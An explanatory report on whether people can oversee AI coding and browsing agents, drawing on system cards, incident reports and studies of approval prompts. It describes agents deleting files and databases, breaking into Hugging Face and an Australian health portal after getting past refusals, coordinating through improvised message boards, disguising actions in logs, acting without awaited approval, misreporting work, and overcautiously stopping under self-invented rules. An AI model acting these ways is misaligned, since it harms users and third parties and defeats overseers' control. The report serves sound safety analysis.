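The figures in the last three rows are for the models' maximum reasoning effort. All the tests ran without the wider safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so the results reflect the models' own tendencies. In the office tests, unauthorised transactions were the most common failure for both models, at 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra. Written instructions about when to ask for consent lowered both models' overall failure rates.

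In the reviewer test, Astra complied every time with a refusal that explicitly told it not to try anything similar. When the obstacle was an ordinary error or warning, it looked for a way around 19% of the time. OpenAI says that these were mostly low-stakes situations. Still, the difference suggests that an agent may obey a clear refusal but try to get around a less explicit barrier, so supervisors would do well to state limits explicitly.

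OpenAI built the hacking test after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In its launch announcement, OpenAI cited the test's result of zero and told customers that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". The system card, which OpenAI revised six days later to say more about the tests' limits, says that the test had only two planted services and can't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. In a separate simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute got Astra to attack targets outside its assignment.

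Sol was also more likely than Astra to mislead users about its work. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, it misrepresented what it had done four times as often. When a search tool was broken, it failed to report this ten times as often. People who supervise an agent by reading its final summary rely on that summary being accurate.

The main findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, were that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. The blogger thezvi, who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. This is mostly a prediction, but OpenAI did find more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra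 than in its predecessor.

### Anthropic's numbers, and the opposite failure

Anthropic's closest equivalent to the hacking test is the Siren evaluation, which it published in November, separately from its system cards. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes how researchers gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Resources useful for the task lay outside the permitted environment, and the researchers recorded separately whether a model tried to reach them and whether it then misused them.

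Claude Mythos 5 misused the resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rates for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models were between 0.6% and 1.6%. As in OpenAI's provocation tests, the models ran without product safeguards, and the rates don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use. The models tried to leave the environment less often when its rules were explicit, which fits with Astra's better behavior after a clear refusal.

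Both companies report large falls in overreach within a few months, on tests they designed and ran themselves. Part of the fall may come from training specifically against overreach. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match its hacking test, although it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training generally.

An agent can also fail its user by doing too little. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises examples from the Mythos 5.2 system card. On open-ended research tasks, the model stopped without running the experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of sessions, compared with 4% for the related Fable 5.1.

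Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, told users who had complained about unfinished work that excessive caution might be the cause. He said that during long sessions Claude sometimes follows rules it has made up so strictly that it refuses actions it is allowed to take. Anthropic had also seen this in models without the latest training changes, including Opus 5.5. Two sets of tests are not enough to show that less overreach causes more unfinished work, especially since changes to instructions and the harness could reduce the early stops. But a low overreach rate is less impressive if the agent achieved it partly by stopping early, and users whose agents keep stopping needlessly have a reason to loosen the agents' limits.

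Developers publish a system card when they release a model, but some unwanted behavior is discovered later. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish individual cases separately from their system cards. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September with six reports. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of case, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

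### Two meanings of "low"

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the remaining risk as low, but they mean different risks. OpenAI wrote in July that misaligned behavior, meaning actions an agent's user would object to, had become more frequent than in earlier deployments but remained low in absolute numbers. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), Anthropic assesses the risk of *catastrophic* harm from misalignment as low. Deleting the wrong three virtual machines would add to OpenAI's count but is far from catastrophic, so an operator can learn little from Anthropic's assessment about whether an agent might wipe a colleague's work.

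The Opus 5.5 assessment relies on Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In it, Anthropic considers the expected harm from known misalignment low and severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment "very unlikely". It thinks catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside Anthropic. If misalignment did threaten such harm through customers' use, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent it. These are expert judgements about rare events, and counting flagged tasks could not confirm them. Anthropic also acknowledges, as a limitation of the report, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

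The July card contains the clearest appeal to human supervision. In it, OpenAI wrote that it is important for users to supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly over long trajectories. This advice comes directly after OpenAI's report that Sol overreached more than its predecessor. OpenAI was therefore asking users to make up for a known weakness in the model, and it offered no evidence in that passage that they could.

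The matching passage in the Astra card doesn't repeat the advice, though people are still part of the safeguards. Inside OpenAI, the monitoring system pages staff who can stop an agent's work, and customers' agents are instructed to pause for approval before certain steps. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behavior and monitoring an additional layer. In the GPT-6.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, OpenAI considers how a model might corrupt safety research and allows that the damage could survive both automated checks and human review.

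Anthropic lists monitoring after the fact, sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, and reviews of proposed code changes as safeguards for its internal use of Claude. OpenAI emphasizes alignment, but according to Exame, Anthropic's documentation for managed agents states that the model's behavior is not a security control. Anthropic therefore tells customers to restrict the agent's network access to the destinations it needs and to review those permissions regularly.

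## What happened in real incidents, and was anyone supervising?

System cards estimate how often agents overreach, mostly from tests in which no user is present. Real incidents can show what people had authorised, whether anyone had to approve the agent's actions, who could see those actions and who noticed the damage. The five incidents here aren't a representative sample, and they can't show how often approval works, because a dangerous command that a user refuses leaves no accident to report.

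In most of the five incidents, nobody was in a position to approve anything, so s in the earlier formula was zero and the catch rate had no effect. These cases show the harm that can occur without a supervisor, but they aren't evidence that a supervisor would have failed. In the Hugging Face breach, however, OpenAI staff saw warnings and let the work continue.

### Users who had switched approval off

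On 9 July 2026, OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card, in which it advised users to supervise the model's coding work. Within a week, the company was explaining why the model had deleted some users' files. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the technology investor Matt Shumer lost "almost ALL" the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, posted a screenshot of a message from Sol stating that it had run destructive tests by mistake and cleared the tables of a live database.

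Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who looked into "a handful of reports" of Codex deleting files. Sottiaux said the deletions happened most often when people ran Codex in full-access mode, without a sandbox or Auto-review. To get a temporary folder, the agent tried to change the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, and then deleted the real home folder. Sottiaux called this an honest mistake, a term Anthropic also uses for one of its four causes of dangerous actions.

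Shumer acknowledged that he had been using full-access mode, so he got no prompt before the deletion. OpenAI has an interest in attributing the problem to users' settings, but its explanation is easy to believe because, with Codex's default sandbox on, an attempt to delete the whole home folder would have failed or needed approval.

It's less certain that a prompt alone would have saved the files. The command was probably meant to tidy up a temporary folder, and the user would have had to notice that the name in the command still referred to the home folder. Lemos's accident would have been even harder to catch, because developers run tests many times a day and a request to run them looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that these tests will empty the live database. Kudish, another user who lost data, recovered it from backups, which help whether or not anyone was paying attention.

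A user can also be present and have no way to stop the agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software hosting company. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing without his permission. Like the OpenAI user who named the three virtual machines, Lemkin had set clear limits, but they existed only as text in a conversation, and the software didn't hold the command for him to approve. An approval prompt would probably have prevented this, since a person who has just declared a freeze has an obvious reason to refuse any change to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate development databases from production ones, a protection that doesn't depend on the user.

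### Test runs that nobody was watching

Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had authorised the models only to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

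The models ran without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its released products, and nobody followed the logs in real time. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July. It had found all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence was easy to find once someone had a reason to look. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

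Approval prompts might have done little good, because the testers, like the model, wrongly assumed that the environment was sealed. In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain, so a tester asked to approve an attack on that name would have had good reason to agree. In all four, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and it continued anyway. Someone reading that reasoning as it appeared could have ended the run, so live monitoring would have been more useful than approving commands one at a time.

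There were even plainer signs in another run, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. To open an account there, it looked for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for the number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated security removed it. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised from the effort involved that this was no longer an exercise. In the last of the three incidents, an unreleased model concluded on its own that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in.

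OpenAI has reported separate cases in which its models went beyond the intended limits of evaluations run by other organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute. These cases also involved reduced safeguards.

The agent that broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026 had been given an ordinary task, researching medical spending. It was an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then went to a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

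The damage appears to have been slight. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI described the data as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

A pause would have had a better chance of working here than in Anthropic's tests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had refused the agent's requests and that the agent found a way around the refusals. Getting past a barrier is expected in a hacking exercise but plainly not in research on health spending, so a person who saw that step would have needed little technical knowledge to object. However, OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. No company can have a person monitor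 each of those, so software would have had to pause the agent when the portal refused its requests.

### The warning that staff let pass

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had authorised its agents to attack test software inside an isolated environment. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It hadn't authorised the agents to use the internet, exchange messages or access anyone else's systems. Auto-review wasn't running, and nobody approved individual commands.

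But people did receive warnings, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

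The agents kept using the service so heavily that it went down on 4 July. Responders then found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet through a different weakness, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

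Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its evaluations, and on 20 July it concluded that its agents were probably the attackers.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board during the attack period and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their remit did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report, so the account of what staff knew and decided comes from the company alone.

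Stopping the run on 27 June would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach by itself, since the agents responsible started later and used another weakness. It might have done so if it had led OpenAI to suspend the whole evaluation until it understood why isolated agents were cooperating. The responders did investigate, and they found the message board. But hacking evaluations are supposed to produce suspicious network activity, so the alert may have seemed explained once they had traced it to one. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board and its significance in early July.

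Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says, more mildly, that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios's description fits the dates better, because staff had known of forbidden internet access for about six weeks when the attack on Hugging Face began.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses elsewhere would have caught the attack. In preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims were made in hindsight, when OpenAI already knew what there was to find. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and the alert on 27 June did not lead anyone to act.

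The company has since told responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule is probably the most useful change to the human part of the system, because a tired person on call no longer has to grasp the full significance of a strange event before stopping it. It will also interrupt a lot of harmless work, and staff who tire of that may become quicker to declare false alarms.

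Wijk and colleagues found that agents successfully disguised some of what they did in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale, which might have misled anyone relying on the logs. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see. If that is right, a reviewer needs to work from those logs rather than the agent's own record of its session.

### Who noticed, and who could stop it

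| Incident | What people had authorised | Approval of single actions | Who noticed, and when | Would a prompt or pause have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an app, with no changes during a freeze | None for the deletion | The user, afterwards | Probably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol deletions, July 2026 | Coding work, often with full access | Usually off | The users, afterwards | Perhaps; a sandbox was the surer protection |
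| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Attacks on fictional targets | None | Anthropic, up to about three months later | Prompts, doubtful; live monitoring, probably |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Research on medical spending | None | OpenAI, within eight weeks | Probably, after the portal's refusals |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Attacks on test software in isolation | None, though staff received alerts | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Only a pause of the whole evaluation |

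The people who notice an agent's behavior may be unable to stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving pages on DseWiki, a German wiki, and that the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The moderators couldn't shut down the agents, and one agent responded to the deletions by posting a workaround for the others. The activity ended abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers who studied the episode inferred from this that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

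In the Medicare incident, OpenAI knew about the breach, but only the Australian authorities could repair the portal. The authorities had not detected the intrusion themselves, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours.

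Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He promised more monitoring during training and said the company would immediately notify anyone affected by a breach, even when it has only partial information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

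## Does the agent stop and ask when it should?

Some of these incidents might have ended early if the agent had asked a question. When the Medicare portal refused its requests, for example, OpenAI's agent could have reported the refusal and waited for instructions. A confirmation policy is meant to produce this behavior, but it works only if the model recognises that its next step needs the user's consent, asks in a way that makes the consequences clear, and waits until a person answers.

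A harness can prompt for approval without relying on the model to decide when to ask, but the rule that triggers the prompt can only match what is in the tool call. An agent working through a browser sends clicks and keystrokes, and a click on "Place order" is almost the same tool call as a click on "Next page". Telling them apart requires understanding what is on the screen, which is probably why developers rely on confirmation policies for this kind of work.

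OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that it trains its models to follow its own rules for high-risk actions and any rules the operator adds. In ChatGPT and the programming interface, it puts its rules in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, so it can change them quickly if it finds a problem, and operators can adapt them to their own products. But the rules are only text that the model has to interpret, and it may ignore them, as Replit's agent ignored the code freeze.

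### How often the model asks

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports an early attempt to measure this for the company's browsing agent. OpenAI first gave a version without safeguards 100 prompts for the kinds of tasks it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight took minutes to reverse, while the other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

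OpenAI then tested the finished agent on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it (its recall). OpenAI also claimed that confirmations had reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%, but gave no calculation. If OpenAI based that claim on the 92% figure, it was assuming that users would catch nearly every mistake the agent asked them about.

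Whether the user catches a mistake depends partly on how the agent words its question. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator says that it has selected all the emails under a certain label and is about to delete them, so the user knows what will be deleted and how much of it. In another, it says that it has drafted an email and asks whether to send it, so the user has to look at the draft to find a wrong address. Similarly, a user who is asked "Shall I set the reminder?" may say yes without checking the date.

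Newer models score higher on the most serious actions. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives Sol 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general. The general score has stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 since GPT-5.2. The card doesn't define the scores, but if they measure recall, Sol fails to ask for confirmation in about 7% of the cases where it should.

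Recall doesn't count needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall, but its user would soon stop reading the questions. The test cases also come from categories that OpenAI had already identified as risky, so they can't show how the model handles risks outside those categories. Averaging gives a missed question about an email label the same weight as one about a large payment. Recall also doesn't measure whether people answer the questions well.

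### The same tests with and without the policy

A better test of a confirmation policy is whether it prevents harm. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI ran its office software tests once without the policy and once with it, which is the default for users. The tasks involve email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, but every task has a safe solution.

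| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
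| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's overall failure rate by more than half and its unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. Astra's overall rate fell by only 0.4 percentage points, and its rate of data exfiltration didn't improve. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, so the small differences for Astra may be due to chance. The clearest sign that the policy still helps Astra is the fall in its unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%.

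Sol's results also show that a model with a high confirmation score can still act without permission. Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, yet it made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4% in the office tests, even with the policy in place. The two sets of tasks differ, and the office tasks are meant to mislead. A model may reliably ask for consent when it recognises the need, but go ahead when it mistakenly treats consent as already given.

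Astra's gain may be small because it had already learned much of the policy in training. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the policy, so it may behave cautiously even without the written instructions. If so, most of the remaining failures would be cases in which Astra doesn't recognise that it needs to ask, and a policy can do little to prevent those.

The results for GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model than Sol, fit this explanation. With the policy, Terra's rate was 4.6% for both unauthorised transactions and data exfiltration, close to Astra's 4.3% and 4.5%. Without it, the two models were much further apart on transactions, at 24.6% for Terra and 6.8% for Astra. The policy seems to remove the failures that a model can recognise from a written rule and to leave a similar number of harder ones in both models. Data exfiltration may be especially hard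 to recognise because, while a purchase has an obvious final step, whether sharing a file is a leak depends on who is allowed to see it.

As models improve, then, a confirmation policy will probably prevent fewer accidents. It's still worth having, since it adds little burden and an unauthorised payment can be expensive. But operators shouldn't treat it as a second safeguard independent of the model's training, because the judgement that leads the model into a mistake also determines whether it asks. The policy is meant to raise s in the earlier formula, the share of harmful actions that a person sees, but it can't do so for actions that the model considers harmless. If the harness can identify payments, a rule that holds all of them for approval avoids this weakness.

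Developers may also want to remove cautious instructions once training appears to make them unnecessary. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI used extra instructions to stop its models from overwriting users' changes. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid this without those instructions, partly to make them more autonomous. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, but the two did equally well when the score also required a correct solution.

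Whether an agent asks when it should also depends on how its confirmation policy is worded and what priority the policy has among the model's instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents based on Astra that run continuously and take on work without waiting for each instruction. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and gave it higher priority than the confirmation policy has in Codex. Early testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and sought consent. OpenAI then revised the policy, which reduced these problems in the situations it retested, including some where the user had told the agent never to ask for permission.

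An agent that runs continuously may also have to ask again when circumstances change. OpenAI tested dots on 49 tasks in which permissions or the scope of the work changed partway through. The agents handled 45 correctly, including all 17 in which the change in permission was explicit. The boundaries were somewhat ambiguous in the four tasks they failed. A supervisor who withdraws permission should therefore say so directly.

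### Asking without waiting for an answer

An agent can recognise that it needs permission, ask for it, and then act without getting it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found this when it tested Astra, according to OpenAI's system card. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of its tool calls, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

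When its instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It attacked open-source software, for example by writing malicious code for a project and creating false identities to deceive the project's developers. In some cases, it first made useful contributions to win their trust. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only two of 500 runs.

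Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead without an answer, after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, it had written in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

The card doesn't give the denominators for the 81% and the 27%. Both may refer to the subset of runs described just before them, in which Astra was more likely to overreach. If going ahead meant attacking an outside target, the 27% can't refer to all 499 runs, because 27% of 499 is about 135 and AISI counted only 60 such runs. It's unclear whether the 27% includes only runs in which Astra had asked. The figures show that this failure happens, but an operator can't use them to estimate how often it would happen in ordinary work.

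It is also unclear whether Astra believed the situation was real. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly worked out that they are fake, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. AISI hasn't settled this and is running further experiments. Even so, an agent that acts freely whenever it believes its environment is simulated can do damage when it's wrong. AISI notes that in real incidents, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their limits.

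The problem is most likely in unattended runs, where nobody can reply. In the log, a request for permission followed by the action can look like an approval unless the reader checks who answered. Operators can avoid relying on the model to wait by having the harness block the action until a person responds, much as Claude Code refuses unapproved tool calls in non-interactive runs.

### Asking what the user meant

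Besides asking for permission, an agent can ask clarifying questions, which can expose a misunderstanding before any dangerous step comes up. In the branch deletion that Anthropic described, the agent could have prevented the accident by asking whether the user meant local or remote branches.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

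Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can judge its own uncertainty to some extent. But it warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures. There is also more to ask about in a complex task, so an agent would probably ask more questions even if it were poor at choosing them.

Claude mostly stopped for reasons unrelated to safety. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. In 13% of stops, Claude wanted to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% it wanted approval before an action. When users interrupted Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude might have avoided some of those interruptions by asking first. Claude itself sorted the reasons into these groups, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's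 staff from checking them against the underlying sessions.

The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic introduced auto mode, which encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so current rates may be lower.

Usage data can't show whether an agent asks at the right time, because nobody knows which requests were missing information. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Ambig-SWE* by removing the information themselves. They took 500 real reports of software problems, each with enough detail to fix the problem, and had a language model rewrite them as vaguer summaries without details such as error messages and code. Another model played the user and could answer the agent's questions from the full report.

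When the researchers required the agents to ask questions, every agent solved more of the vague problems. The largest improvement was 74% over the same agent's result without questions. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports. The agents almost never asked questions without an explicit prompt.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave each agent either the full or the vague version and let it decide whether to ask. In the neutral instruction, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest, that asking questions was critical to success.

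| Model | Vague task, no question (neutral) | Clear task, needless question (neutral) | Vague task, no question (strong) | Clear task, needless question (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When the instruction to ask questions was stronger, only Claude Sonnet 4 both missed fewer vague tasks and asked fewer needless questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also missed fewer vague tasks but asked many more needless questions, and Llama asked about almost everything. Deepseek asked less often when told that questions were critical, and Qwen never asked. An instruction that works with one model may therefore fail with another, so an operator who changes models should test the confirmation policy again.

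The models also differed in the questions they asked. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Deepseek often asked for technical details that the user was unlikely to know. Qwen averaged about six questions per task, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, but learned only slightly more from the answers. Supervisors have to spend time on every question, including the ones the agent could have answered itself.

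These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also removed more detail than real users typically leave out, which should have made the gaps easier to notice, and their simulated user may have been more cooperative than a real one. They counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so the results are weak evidence of how agents handle problems they discover an hour into their work. More recent research, such as *Asking What Matters* (2026), measures which kinds of information most improve an agent's chance of success and uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

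*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions that agents make later in their work without raising them with the user. Part of the test uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. In one, the agent's cleanup risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. The researchers gave eight other models the record up to the user's objection and asked them to find the decision that needed the user's attention. The models scored between about 0.26 and 0.52 out of 1. They had no coding task to finish, so an agent's focus on finishing its work can't be the only reason it fails to ask. It's also hard to tell which decisions the user would want to make.

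## Do people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them?

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the person recognises a harmful command and refuses it. Anthropic measured this catch rate (c in the earlier formula) in the experiment it published in August 2026. People refused only about one in seven dangerous commands.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and answered approval prompts during the session. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

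The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two rejected a command, and subtraction gives the remaining numbers.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

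Chance can't explain a gap this large. The 95% confidence interval for the testers' catch rate runs from about 12% to 16%.

The table also shows that these testers would have added little to the reviewer. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, six more than the reviewer alone, which raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have had to answer every prompt in every session to catch those six.

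The testers did worst on the commands that the reviewer model wrongly allowed. They refused 5.2% of these (six of 116), compared with 14.6% of the commands that it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands probably looked less dangerous than others to both the testers and the model. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the commands.

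An older set of cases is slightly more favorable to human approval. In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had overstepped during employees' work, and the reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine. Anthropic had collected these actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or the problem was discovered later, so employees may have stopped some of the nine that the reviewer missed. Anthropic doesn't report how many were refused and how many were discovered later. The set also can't be used to calculate a human catch rate, because it excludes actions that nobody noticed.

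A catch rate also means little without a false-positive rate, since a tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the testers or the reviewer in this experiment. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission requests. If the testers refused harmless requests about that often, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so at least some of them were reading the requests. The reviewer's high score probably doesn't come from indiscriminate blocking either, because in March it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls.

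### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Three interviewees said they pay less attention to requests when the agent works in a controlled environment. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in such an environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. An environment built for a study is highly controlled, so Anthropic may have tested people in the setting where they pay the least attention.

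People also know more about their own systems than testers do. Someone who sees a command to clear their own database may remember that it holds customers' orders, but a tester has never used the database before. This knowledge should matter less for commands that are dangerous on any system, which seem to be the kind Anthropic used.

Other features of the design could have raised the catch rate. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while the real accidents described earlier often came from commands that looked routine, such as running tests or cleaning up a temporary folder. Willison (2026) describes an attack that would be even harder to spot. An outside software package includes instructions for the agent to download model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches the files secretly sends out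 the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. A person who saw the command in an approval prompt would have little reason to refuse it either.

It's also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in a chart caption, as quoted by Willison. It doesn't break down the results by experience, though even an attentive person can't judge a shell command they can't read.

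Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show how the 13.6% catch rate is distributed. Everyone might have roughly a one in seven chance of noticing a dangerous command, or one person in seven might be a careful reader who notices nearly all of them while the rest notice none. If such careful readers exist, an employer could find them and give them the important approvals. Otherwise, it would have to change the conditions in which everyone works. The testers' catch rate fell as sessions went on, which suggests that conditions matter at least to some extent.

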